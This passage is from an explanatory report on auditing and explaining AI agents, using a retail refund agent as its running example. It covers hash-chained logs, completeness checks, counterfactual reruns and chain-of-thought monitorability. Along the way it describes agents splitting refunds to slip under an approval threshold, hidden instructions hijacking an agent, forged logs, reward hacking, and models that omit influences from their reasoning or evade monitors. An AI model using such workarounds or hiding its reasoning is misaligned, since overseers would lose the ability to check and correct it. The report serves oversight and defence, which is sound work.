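| 4 | 1 | 14:00:31 | Agent | Requests a refund of €2,000 to the original card | Passed to enforcement point |
| 5 | 4 | 14:00:31 | Enforcement point | Applies rule 7, version 2: hold refunds above €375 | Held for a clerk |
| 6 | 5 | 14:02:10 | Clerk 12 | Approves; screen showed the photo and policy version 11 | Released |
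| 7 | 6 | 14:02:11 | Payment system | Pays €2,000 to the original card | Confirmation 88120 |
| 8 | 7 | 14:02:20 | Agent | Emails the customer | Sent after ten-minute delay |

The agent had retrieved an old version of the policy instead of the current one, version 12. The clerk's screen showed the same old version, so the clerk had little chance of noticing the error. If step 3 had recorded only "policy retrieved", the auditor would probably have blamed the model or the clerk.

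Logs often leave out the details that matter most. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that records a call to a database but not the query or the data that came back. The paper also shows that a single missing field can make a whole class of rules impossible to check. If the retailer doesn't record approvals, nobody can later establish whether clerks approved the large refunds, however many other events it logs.

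The trace should also record failed attempts. If the enforcement point refuses a refund of €2,000 and the agent then requests two of €1,000, an auditor who sees only the successful requests will miss the workaround. The trace should include the rule's version because rules change, and an auditor needs to know what rule 7 required when it was applied.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) records the action the model proposed separately from the command that ran, which would reveal any change made between the approval and the payment. It leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because the reasoning may be confidential and some model developers may forbid customers to log it. Reasoning can help an investigator decide where to look, but it may not reflect what caused the action.

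A company can't rely on an agent's own summary of its work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) examined 5,115 sessions and found that agents' reports mentioned an average of 9.4% of the actions the agents had taken. Some shortening is inevitable, since the median session had 59 actions, but an auditor can't reconstruct a session from a tenth of its steps. Software should therefore log each event as it happens. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites compliance guidance that warns against reconstructing the record after the work is finished.

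Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In a simulated incident, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for the safety check that had evaluated a harmful command. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search of the relevant field returned only the correct one. They wrote both the incident and the queries, so the gap may be smaller in practice.

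### Integrity: detecting changes to the record

Someone at the retailer might want to make the €2,000 mistake look smaller. The usual protection is a hash chain. A hash function turns data of any length into a short code, and the chain computes each entry's code from the entry and the code before it:

*h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)*

A toy version is small enough to work by hand. Let *H(a, b)* be the remainder when 7*a* + *b* is divided by 97, and let the chain start from 0. Reduce three entries of the trace to one number each: the order number (2210), the refund in euros (2000) and the number of emails sent (1). Then

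- *h(1)* is the remainder of (7 × 0 + 2210) ÷ 97, which is 76;
- *h(2)* is the remainder of (7 × 76 + 2000) ÷ 97, which is 10;
- *h(3)* is the remainder of (7 × 10 + 1) ÷ 97, which is 71.

Now someone changes the refund in entry 2 from 2000 to 200.

| Entry | Original value | Original hash | Value after the change | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2210 | 76 | 2210 | 76 |
| 2 | 2000 | 10 | 200 | 53 |
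| 3 | 1 | 71 | 1 | 81 |

An auditor who recomputes the chain gets 53 for entry 2 but finds 10 in the log, which shows that something is wrong. If the forger replaces the 10 with 53, entry 3 no longer matches. But a forger who can write to the whole log can also replace 71 with 81, which makes the chain consistent again. Only someone who kept the original final hash, 71, can prove the log has changed.

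The retailer therefore has to lodge the latest hash regularly with someone outside its control, a practice known as anchoring. It doesn't have to hand over the log, and with a real hash function the code doesn't reveal what is in the entries. (The toy function is much too weak for real use. A refund of €2,097 would give the same hash as one of €2,000. SHA-256, a common real function, has about 10⁷⁷ possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same one.)

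Digitally signed records still need anchoring if the retailer holds the signing key. Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge this about their own product. An operator with access to both the database and the signing system could rewrite the history and sign it again, and only someone with an earlier copy would notice.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these protections by tampering with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. A hash chain alone detected nine out of ten edits and deletions. It missed the one at the end of the log because, in their design, an entry's hash is stored only in the next entry. The chain alone also never detected a fork, in which the operator keeps two versions of the log and shows them to different people. With anchoring, the system detected every attack.

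For the retailer, emailing the latest hash to its outside auditor every hour would probably be enough. Companies can also use a timestamping service or a public register. Bindschaedler and colleagues favour a public blockchain for disputes between companies that never agreed on a neutral party, though they did not test the alternatives. They estimate that anchoring 100,000 entries, in batches of 100, would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum network and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it.

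Anchoring doesn't protect entries made since the last anchor, so with hourly emails, an intruder can still rewrite up to an hour of entries. More frequent anchoring shortens this window but can't eliminate it. An intruder who controls the logging software can also write false new entries, which the chain will protect just as well as true ones.

### Completeness: finding actions that nobody logged

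A hash chain cannot reveal an action that was never recorded in it. If the agent's program pays a refund without writing an entry, the other entries still form a valid chain.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with a coding agent that kept a hash chain over its own record. They altered the program to leave out one of the model's replies in 14 runs and to invent a sentence in another 14. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

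Records also lose content by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used research agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several at once, the program rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This fault and a similar one affected 19 of 28 runs in one set of tests. Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered records with an outside record and found that 33 would have misled a reader. Nearly all of those 33 came from SWE-agent, and nothing in them would have alerted a reader to the gap.

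To check for completeness, the auditor needs a second record that the agent and its operators don't write. For refunds, the payment provider's statement is the obvious choice. If the statement lists 10,000 refunds for March and the agent's log lists 9,998, at least two payments are missing from the log. Equal totals would not be enough to show that the log is complete, because one missing refund and one invented refund cancel each other out. The auditor should match individual refunds by their unique number and amount, checking the statement against the log to find payments that the log omits, and the log against the statement to find entries for payments that never happened.

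Keeping a record outside the agent's own program works well for coding agents. Dai and colleagues recorded everything that passed between the program and the model, then compared this with the program's own record. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. But none of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that produced it. Language models assessed the frameworks, though two models from different companies gave the same result for all 16.

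The second record is also incomplete. The payment provider can confirm that €2,000 left the account, but not that the agent sent it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical firm whose mail server lists four emails from the agent's account while the agent's signed log lists three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logging system, the log may have lost the entry, or an employee may have used the same account. The agent therefore needs an account that no person uses.

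Developers can prevent many gaps by writing the log entry before releasing the action. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) calls this completeness "by construction", since no designated effect can happen until its entry exists. At the retailer, the enforcement point would save the refund request to the log and only then send it to the payment system. Refunds would therefore stop whenever the log is unavailable. The guarantee fails if the agent has another way to pay, so the comparison with the payment provider is still necessary.

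### Reproducibility: why storing the inputs is not enough

An auditor can't simply rerun the agent to see what it did, because the model's output is partly random. The model developer may also have withdrawn the model by the time of the audit.

The retailer therefore has to store the model's outputs as well as its inputs. With both, an auditor can replay the refund by feeding the stored outputs into the retailer's software and checking that it makes the same tool calls, which tests everything except the model.

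Rerunning the model can still show how likely the mistake was. Suppose the auditor gives it the stored inputs 100 times. If it requests the full refund 97 times, the mistake was almost certain under those conditions, whereas three times would mean it was unlikely. The auditor can also swap in version 12 of the policy and see whether the full refunds stop, which would be good evidence that the old policy caused the mistake.

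These tests need the exact text the model received, which may differ from the documents in the retailer's files. When a long task produces more text than the model can process at once, many agents replace the earlier part with a summary, which can omit a rule. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends recording which identifiers and fixed constraints remain after each summary, with a pointer to the full transcript. Otherwise the auditor might find the returns policy in the files and wrongly assume that the model still had it.

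Storing all this takes less space and time than one might expect. Each entry in Bindschaedler and colleagues' system takes up 512 bytes and adds about 48 microseconds, compared with 272 bytes and 20 microseconds for a plain log. These measurements come mostly from simulated work on one computer. At eight entries per refund, 10,000 refunds a month would produce about 41 megabytes of entries, and logging would delay each refund by less than half a millisecond. Emails, photos and model outputs need far more space. At 2 megabytes per refund, they would add 20 gigabytes a month, which is still cheap to store. The retailer can keep them in separate storage and put only their hashes in the log.

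Checking tool calls against policy adds more delay than logging them. Nian and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for a system that checks each call before recording it, which is still short compared with the seconds a model may take to respond.

### Traces across several agents and organisations

When agents delegate work, each log entry needs a link to the step that caused it, even if another agent took that step. Without these links, an auditor may see which agent made a payment but not which one asked for it. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of logging methods, finds that recording messages between agents requires extra information about how those agents are related.

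Suppose the retailer's agent asks the courier company's agent whether the table left the warehouse intact, and the courier's agent says it did not. The two companies keep separate logs, and their clocks may differ by several seconds. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, the courier's entry would contain the hash of the retailer's request, the identity of the agent that made it and the scope of the authority that agent passed on. If the companies later disagree about who asked for what, an outsider can check that both entries refer to the same request. The design doesn't force either company to hand over its log, so their contract must require it.

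If the links are missing, investigators can recover only part of the chain. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides statistical signals in each agent's choice of words so that an auditor can tell which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82–87% of the text correctly. In a harder test with all agent identifiers removed, agent-level accuracy fell to 22–24%. The method also can't show whether an agent made a payment.

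#### OpenTelemetry's conventions

Companies can link records more easily if their software uses the same format. IMDA suggests OpenTelemetry, an open standard that engineers already use to follow requests through ordinary software. OpenTelemetry records each step as a span, with its own identifier, the identifier of its parent span, a start and end time, and a trace identifier shared by all steps of the task. Programs can pass these identifiers in web requests, so a trace can continue inside another company's systems.

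OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI define common names for fields such as the agent, the model and the tool, and distinguish between calling a model, invoking an agent and running a tool. In 2025 the project still labelled the conventions as in development. Researchers have proposed other formats, such as *AgentTrace* (2026), which covers a model's reasoning and context as well as its actions.

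Adopting OpenTelemetry doesn't automatically give a company an audit trail. The conventions leave out message content and tool call parameters by default because they may be sensitive, so the retailer would have to switch on the fields that contain the amount and the card. Engineers also often keep only a sample of traces to save money. A sample is enough for finding slow software, but an auditor may need a refund that it left out. The standard defines only a format, so the retailer also has to protect the stored traces against changes.

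### What the frameworks require

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records should help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification: the period of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

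Articles 19 and 26(6) require the deployer and the provider (the company that puts the system on the market under its name) to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Other EU or national laws, especially on data protection, may set different periods, and banks keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires. Six months is short for some disputes. A rejected job applicant who first suspects discrimination a year later may find that the recruiter has lawfully deleted the logs.

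Although these articles don't cover the refund agent, the retailer has good reason to keep complete traces for at least as long as customers can dispute a refund. But the logs contain personal data, including customers' emails and photos, so the retailer can't keep everything forever.

The other frameworks are less specific about time. The OECD asks for traceability of data sets, processes and decisions so that people can analyse a system's outputs and respond to inquiries. Under China's TC260 framework, operators should keep logs of system and user activity, and China's national cybersecurity response centre recommends a complete log-auditing mechanism for OpenClaw.

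Singapore's framework gives more guidance on how to use the logs. IMDA advises companies to set alert thresholds, for example when an agent repeats a tool call too often, and to decide in advance how to respond to each alert. It also recommends making records of failures impossible to delete, running regular audits, and giving priority to monitoring high-risk activities such as payments. The retailer should not set that priority by amount alone, because detailed traces of only the large refunds would miss the small mistakes that cost it €3,960 a month.

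Detailed technical standards are still being developed. According to Zhao and colleagues, the international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was at the final-draft stage in September 2026, and its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. Some drafts have gaps that matter for agents. Zhao and colleagues point to a draft on agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Its seven minimum audit fields include the action an agent requested but not parameters such as the recipient, so a log could meet this minimum without showing, for example, who received a payment.

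### From a log to an audit

A log is a collection of records. In an audit, someone compares those records with a standard and reaches a conclusion, which depends on who the auditor is, what they can see and which standard they apply.

Internal auditors work for the retailer but should not belong to the team that runs the agent. They know the systems and can usually get access quickly, but they have the same employer as the people whose work they check. External auditors are more independent but may see only what the retailer chooses to show them, so they should get the payment provider's statement directly from the provider. They should also be able to verify the log with their own tools, since Oswal and Cadeddu point out that a check run on the vendor's system still requires trusting the vendor. An exported log should include the period it covers and whether it is complete for that period,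 and should count as incomplete if the software can't determine this.

More access lets an auditor draw stronger conclusions. An auditor who has only the log can check it for internal contradictions. One who also has the payment statement can look for missing refunds, and one who has the stored inputs and a working copy of the agent can test what caused a mistake. Encryption can keep auditors from seeing more than the audit needs. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' system, an auditor who investigates three events out of a thousand gets the keys to only those three.

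The criteria have to be fixed before anyone looks at the evidence, or the retailer could adjust them to fit. Zhao and colleagues adapt this from an international standard for assurance engagements, in which a practitioner checks a statement against suitable criteria. They ask for the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. For example, the claim "A clerk approves our large refunds" becomes "for every refund above €375 that the agent issued from 1 to 31 March, the approval system contains a clerk's earlier approval of that amount to that card". The auditor can then conclude that the records support the claim, contradict it or leave it undecidable.

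Suppose the payment provider lists 100 such refunds. The approval system contains a matching approval for 97 of them. For one, a clerk approved €1,500 but the provider paid €2,000. For the other two, the approval records for that hour were lost when the retailer moved its data to a new server. The mismatch contradicts the claim, whatever the missing records contained. Without that mismatch, the auditor couldn't tell whether the claim was true, because a missing record doesn't prove that nobody approved the refund. The auditor should report the lost records as a separate failure.

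The approval records must also come from a system the agent doesn't control. If the agent writes "clerk approved" in its own log, the auditor's only evidence of the approval is the agent's claim. Even a genuine approval doesn't show that the clerk understood the request. Zhao and colleagues haven't tested their method, but it makes it much harder for a company to present a vague promise as a verified fact.

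An audit's criteria also determine which mistakes it can find. The refund for the dining table would pass this audit because a clerk approved €2,000 before the payment, but it would fail an audit of whether the agent applied the current returns policy.

The retailer's log gains 80,000 entries a month, and an AI model is a good way to search it for faults. In tests by Dai and colleagues, three models identified the fault an agent had been working on in 74–91% of runs when they had the agent's record, compared with at most 17% when they had only the finished code. They were much worse at judging whether the record was true. The model with the best balance flagged 49% of altered records and 5% of clean ones, while a human panel flagged 37% and 10%. The models also claimed that independent evidence backed their answers far more often than it did. An AI reader can help the auditor find the outdated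 policy in step 3, but the auditor should still check the payment against the provider's statement.

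## Explainability: accounts of why an agent acted

A complete trace of an agent's steps may not show why it made a decision. Suppose a customer reports that a desk lamp has started to flicker 40 days after delivery. That is too late to return an unwanted lamp, but the retailer still refunds faulty ones. The agent looks at the customer's blurred photo, opens the customer record and refuses the refund, writing that the photo doesn't show a fault. The record contains a note calling the customer a "frequent returner". An auditor could reconstruct every step and still not know whether the photo or the note led the agent to refuse.

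### Who needs an explanation, and for what

| Person | Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Refused customer | Why did you refuse, and what can I do about it? | The rule and facts that decided the case, and a way to contest them |
| Clerk overseeing the agent | Should I step in now? | The next action and the agent's grounds for it, readable in seconds |
| Engineer | What do I have to fix? | The step where the run went wrong, and a test showing that a change there helps |
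| Regulator | Does the agent treat people lawfully? | Reasons and outcomes for many cases, with evidence that the reasons are true |

An explanation that suits one of these people may be useless to another. The customer's letter would not help the engineer, who needs test results. The regulator needs many cases because each refusal may look reasonable on its own even if the agent refuses people with foreign names more often.

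NIST's AI Risk Management Framework distinguishes explainability, which concerns how a system reached its output, from interpretability, which concerns what the output means to the user given the system's purpose. Engineers mostly need explainability, while customers mostly need interpretability. AI researchers, however, use "interpretability" for methods that examine a model's internal workings, which is close to what NIST calls explainability.

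### Why scoring the inputs is not enough

Before agents, researchers mostly explained single predictions. Two popular methods, SHAP and LIME, score how much each input pushed a prediction up or down. For a credit model, they might show that a high income helped an applicant and two missed payments hurt. This works because the model makes one prediction from a fixed list of inputs.

An agent makes a series of predictions, and each step changes the input to the next. Scoring the last step for order 3054 might show that the words "no visible fault" most influenced the refusal, but the agent wrote those words itself one step earlier. The score also wouldn't explain why the agent opened the customer record or didn't ask for a clearer photo.

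Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, compared input scores with explanations based on traces. They first trained two simple classifiers to sort job adverts into IT and non-IT jobs, then altered the adverts slightly and checked whether the most influential words kept their ranking. The rank correlation was 0.86 for one classifier and 0.61 for the other, where 1 means an identical ranking.

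They then collected traces from agents working on 50 airline customer-service tasks and 33 web-research tasks. A GPT-5 model read each trace, without knowing whether the run had succeeded, and flagged six kinds of fault. In the airline tasks, agents lost track of the state of the task in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Runs with this fault succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without it. (The paper's abstract calls this a 49% reduction, which is the relative drop.)

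To combine the two approaches, the researchers reduced each airline trace to six yes-or-no features and applied SHAP to a model that predicted success from them. SHAP sensibly ranked two faults highest: actions that didn't fit the goal, and losing track of the task. But the ranking describes all the runs together, so an engineer can't use it to find out what broke a particular one.

The conclusion is sound, but the experiment adds only modest support. The team never applied SHAP to an agent's individual steps, so they didn't measure how badly it performs there. Their fault rates imply 31 successful airline runs, but their overall results list 28. Only two web runs succeeded. Neither involved a wrong choice of tool, a fault found in 48% of the failures. Even if the fault were equally common among successes, though, there would be about a 27% chance of seeing it in neither run.

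### Four sources of explanation

#### The trace

An explanation built from the trace links each action to what the agent had seen by then, which can rule out some causes. For example, if the agent had never opened the customer record, the note in it couldn't have influenced the refusal. But the trace can't show which of the things the agent read influenced its action.

#### The chain of thought

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. For order 3054, the model might write that the photo shows no fault and that the policy therefore requires a refusal. This reasoning is easy to collect and read, but it is only a hypothesis about why the model acted, because the note may also have influenced it.

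#### Reruns with one input changed

As with the outdated returns policy, an engineer can test the hypothesis by changing one input and rerunning the agent, using copies of the live tools so that no money moves. Suppose 100 of these counterfactual reruns in each condition gave these results:

| | Blurred photo | Clear photo of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| With the note | 94 refusals | 8 refusals |
| Without the note | 21 refusals | 3 refusals |

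Removing the note prevents 73 refusals, and replacing the photo prevents 86. That adds up to 159, although there were only 94 refusals to prevent. The double counting arises because the two inputs worked together, with the blurred photo counting far more heavily when the note was there. Shapley values, a method from game theory, divide the effect fairly. They average what each input adds when the other is absent and when it is present:

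- the note adds ½ × [(8 − 3) + (94 − 21)] = 39 refusals;
- the blurred photo adds ½ × [(21 − 3) + (94 − 8)] = 52 refusals.

These sum to 91, the difference in refusals between the conditions with the most and the fewest. The chain of thought therefore included the larger cause but omitted another three-quarters as large.

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, applies the same approach to an agent's steps. In one example, a support agent reads a hidden instruction to issue a refund, looks up the order, decides to pay and then pays. Blaming the payment step would be a mistake because the agent had already decided to pay. The method has the model redo one step, lets the agent continue from there, and counts how often the bad outcome recurs. Redoing an early step also redoes everything after it, so harmless early steps can appear to have caused the outcome. Shah therefore selects the latest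 step at which redoing the decision still clearly changes the outcome. Asking a language model to find the faulty step by reading the transcript works much less well, with an accuracy of about 14% at best on one benchmark.

Shah tested the method on artificial cases with known causes. In one case, the run failed only if two steps both went wrong. The method assigned them 0.44 and 0.45, close to an equal split of the true total of 0.91. Shah left out real tools with side effects, so the method has not yet been shown to work on them.

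*CausalFlow* (2026) also replaces a step and reruns the rest, looking for a small change that turns a failure into a success. Such a change is useful to the engineer, but it doesn't always identify the cause of the failure. For example, asking the customer for a second photo might have prevented the refusal, even though the note helped to cause it.

Rerunning an agent with one input changed shows how it tends to behave under that change. This is strong evidence of a cause, but it is not a record of what happened inside the model the first time. Someone also has to think of the right input to change, so the effect of a customer's name, for example, will go untested if nobody suspects it mattered.

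#### The model's internal states

A model converts text into long lists of numbers called activations. The most convincing way to interpret them is to change them and see how the output changes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an experiment where researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A map of the computation suggested that the model first represented Texas and then answered Austin. When the researchers replaced the representation of Texas with one of California, the model answered Sacramento. Making such a map takes a lot of expert work for each prompt.

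Anthropic's natural language autoencoders are easier to use at scale. One copy of the model describes an activation in a few English phrases, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description. The rebuilt activations capture about 60–80% of the variation in the originals. Šekrst and Geld object that a description can identify an activation without being true of it, just as "the customer who always complains" may pick out the right person even if that person has complained only once.

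Anthropic checked its main findings by other means. In one test, researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description of a rhyme the model was planning and adjusted the activation to match. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. The objection is therefore strongest for descriptions that nobody has tested this way, which would include most of the descriptions a company collected in daily use.

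*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) tests whether the model's state just before each tool call shows that a tool is needed or that the call is risky. A warning at that point could help a clerk decide whether to intervene, but a signal that predicts a risky call may not have caused it. The retailer could use these methods by itself only if its model were openly downloadable or the model developer gave it access.

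### A minimal explanation packet for one refusal

Since each source of explanation has gaps, Chaduvula and colleagues propose combining them in a "minimal explanation packet". It consists of the explanation, the evidence behind it, and signals of how far to trust it. For order 3054, the packet could look like this:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Explanation | The agent refused because the photo did not show a fault. A note calling the customer a frequent returner also counted against the request. |
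| Evidence and context | The customer's email and photo; the customer record with the note; the current returns policy; each tool call and its result; the chain of thought, which mentions only the photo |
| Verification signals | 94 refusals in 100 unchanged reruns, 21 without the note, 8 with a clear photo; a warning that the chain of thought is incomplete; a warning that the policy does not allow refusals because of past returns |

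The verification signals matter most here. Without them, the packet would contain a tidy explanation that was backed by a real photo and a real policy but left out the note. The signals let a clerk see that the agent broke the policy, and the clerk should then reconsider the request. They also let the engineer see that the fix is to stop showing the agent the note.

Rerunning the agent hundreds of times for every refused refund would be excessive. The retailer could reserve reruns for complaints and a random sample of refusals, and give everyone else an explanation based on the trace. Not everyone should receive the whole packet. The customer needs the explanation and a way to contest it, while the regulator needs the verification signals from many packets. Chaduvula and colleagues leave large-scale human evaluation to future work, so it is unclear whether packets improve decisions.

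### How often stated reasons leave out a cause

The gap in the example is invented, but researchers regularly find gaps like it. The best-known experiment is Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The researchers added hints to questions, such as a remark that an expert favours a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. They used six types of hint, as *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) notes. The models revealed the hint in 1–20% of cases, according to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026).

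This share measures faithfulness, the degree to which a stated reason matches what produced the answer. It varies greatly with the test. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* also cites a 2026 study of 12 openly downloadable models that found faithfulness between 39.7% and 89.9%, depending more on training method than on model size. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A monitor that relied on the model's stated reasoning would therefore have missed nearly all the helpful hints the model received.

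Most of these tests put the hint in the user's question, whereas an agent gets much of its information from tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) compared hints in the two places. The researchers gave 15 open-weight models questions on which opinions differ, together with signs of what the user would like to hear, such as the user's politics. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. The researchers then counted how many of the answers that followed the preference came with reasoning that stated the decision to tailor the answer.

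All 15 models stated it less often when the information came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for one model to 77 for another. The models also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails than when they read a summary. If *F* is the share of answers that follow the preference and *V* is the share of those whose reasoning states the decision, then the share that follow it silently is

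*F × (1 − V)*

For example, if half the answers follow the preference and the decision appears in the reasoning for 30% of those, 35% of all answers follow the preference without that disclosure.

Instructions did not reliably solve the problem. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points. Asking them to name the sources of their information narrowed it for seven of the 15, but sometimes only because they became less open about what the user had told them. The study is a limited test of agents because the researchers inserted the tool call themselves and the models answered questions instead of taking actions. Even so, the "frequent returner" note reached the refund agent through a tool, and these models were least open about being influenced by information from tools.

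Part of the gap between agents' stated reasoning and what they do comes from poor execution. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) tested whether models' final answers followed from their intermediate steps. On a fact-checking dataset, the gap reached 0.63, but it fell to 0.03 or less when a tool did the final calculation. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that agents usually carried out the decisions they stated but drew wrong conclusions from their own reasoning. The measured inconsistency rate varied about tenfold with the method used to extract the stated decision from the text, so faithfulness scores from different papers are a poor basis for ranking models.

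The result about tools strengthens the case for having the model fill in a form and fixed code make the decision. The reason sent to the customer would then contain the rule that the code actually used. The model could still misjudge the photo, perhaps because of the note, but its judgment is a single claim that a clerk can check against the photo.

### Why incomplete reasoning is still worth monitoring

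A chain of thought can be an incomplete explanation and still reveal misconduct. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is whether a monitor can use the text to detect misbehaviour. The paper argues that a model needs to write out its steps to succeed at difficult tasks. To split a €2,000 refund into six payments below the €375 threshold and spread them over several customers, a hijacked agent would have to plan, and a monitor could probably read the plan. A biased judgement about a photo needs no plan, so it may leave no sign in the text.

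The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by cheating. Models often reveal their intention when the cheating takes several steps of reasoning, but frequently don't mention it when the cheating is simple.

Emmons and colleagues measured two parts of monitorability: legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). On difficult questions, five models scored 97–99.9% of the maximum for legibility and 95–99.4% for coverage. These results reflect favourable conditions, as the researchers included only questions the models answered correctly, used Google's Gemini models as graders, and did not test models that were trying to hide something.

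Newer models may be harder to monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's chain of thought is less useful to a monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A second model answered questions about each model's behavior, such as whether a hint had influenced it, using the chain of thought, the actions or both. It did worse on Astra than on Sol when it saw only the chain of thought, and generally worse when it saw both. Most of the decline came from chains of thought that were short or nearly empty, and the gap narrowed when Astra wrote more. In some health questions, however, even long chains of thought gave a reason that seemed independent of the hint when the hint had influenced the answer.

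Astra was easier to monitor from its actions alone, in some tests because its final answers acknowledged outside influences more openly. In another test, though, it scored better because it was clumsier than its predecessor at hiding confidential figures, not because it was more open.

Astra is also better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI gave models instructions for their chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters or thinking about something unrelated. Among texts of similar length, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5. A model that can write about a sunlit desk while answering a history question could also, in principle, write about one reason while acting on another.

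Most of the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes from tests in which OpenAI told it to, but in some cases it tried just because it knew about them. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. In one set of sabotage tests, it almost never evaded a sensitive monitor with access to both its reasoning and its actions. The retailer should therefore monitor tool calls as well as reasoning, and treat an empty chain of thought as missing evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) likewise concludes that developers need ways to check models besides reading their reasoning.

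A change in model design could reduce monitorability further. Astra uses "looped Transformers", which repeat part of the model's internal computation. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Training models to produce reasoning that looks acceptable can also damage monitorability.

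### Rights to an explanation

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for deployers to interpret and use their output properly. Developers must also supply instructions that cover a system's abilities and limits and, where relevant, information that helps deployers explain its output. These duties help deployers more than people who are refused something because of that output.

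Article 86 gives the person affected by a decision their own right to an explanation from the deployer. The right covers decisions based on the output of most Annex III systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right could apply to a rejected job applicant but not to the customer with the flickering lamp.

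The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, can apply more widely because it isn't limited to the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. It gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself such a decision when a lender draws strongly on the score. By the same reasoning, the rule may still cover a refusal issued by a clerk who almost always follows the agent's recommendation.

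In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the same court decided what the information must include. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A mathematical formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be.

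That is close to a counterfactual rerun, and the requirement to explain what was "actually applied" is a problem for a company that passes on its agent's chain of thought. If the chain of thought mentions only the photo but the note also affected the decision, the company has not explained what was actually applied. It is unclear whether refusing a €90 refund is significant enough for these rules to apply. Refusing a €2,000 claim for a dining table is more likely to qualify, particularly if the customer had a legal right to the money.

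The OECD's principles call for plain information, where feasible and useful, about the data, factors and logic behind an output, so that people can understand the output and challenge it if it harms them. The qualifier "where feasible" gives companies a lot of discretion over what to disclose. China's TC260 framework recommends that developers keep improving explainability and clearly explain a system's internal structure, reasoning logic and results. Current methods cannot yet do this fully for a large language model.

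### Can evidence replace understanding?

Since complete explanations are out of reach, some researchers argue for a different standard. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, points out that security experts have never fully understood the systems they protect. They relied on tests, logs and limits instead, and accepted the remaining risk. Agents make this harder because they act quickly and explain themselves fluently, so people may accept a plausible account in place of evidence. Dykstra argues that partial understanding is acceptable if it meets six conditions:

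- its scope and assumptions are explicit;
- people can inspect the evidence;
- someone is responsible;
- the remaining unknowns are visible;
- people can act on what they know;
- someone keeps all of this up to date.

The refund agent could meet these conditions. The retailer would state which refunds the agent may decide, keep traces and error rates, name an owner, admit that it can't fully explain how the model judges photos, let a clerk overrule the agent, and repeat the tests after each update. This would satisfy the engineer and meet most of a regulator's needs. A standard that required full understanding would rule out every large language model, including those that make fewer mistakes than the clerks they replace.

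The customer could still object that a 1% error rate is a good reason to use the agent, but not a reason to refuse this particular refund. People who are refused something need to know why, so they can check whether the facts are right and decide whether to complain. Many would add that a company owes reasons to the people it affects as a matter of respect, even when its decision is correct. Dykstra's conditions allow people to contest decisions, but that is hard to do without knowing the grounds.

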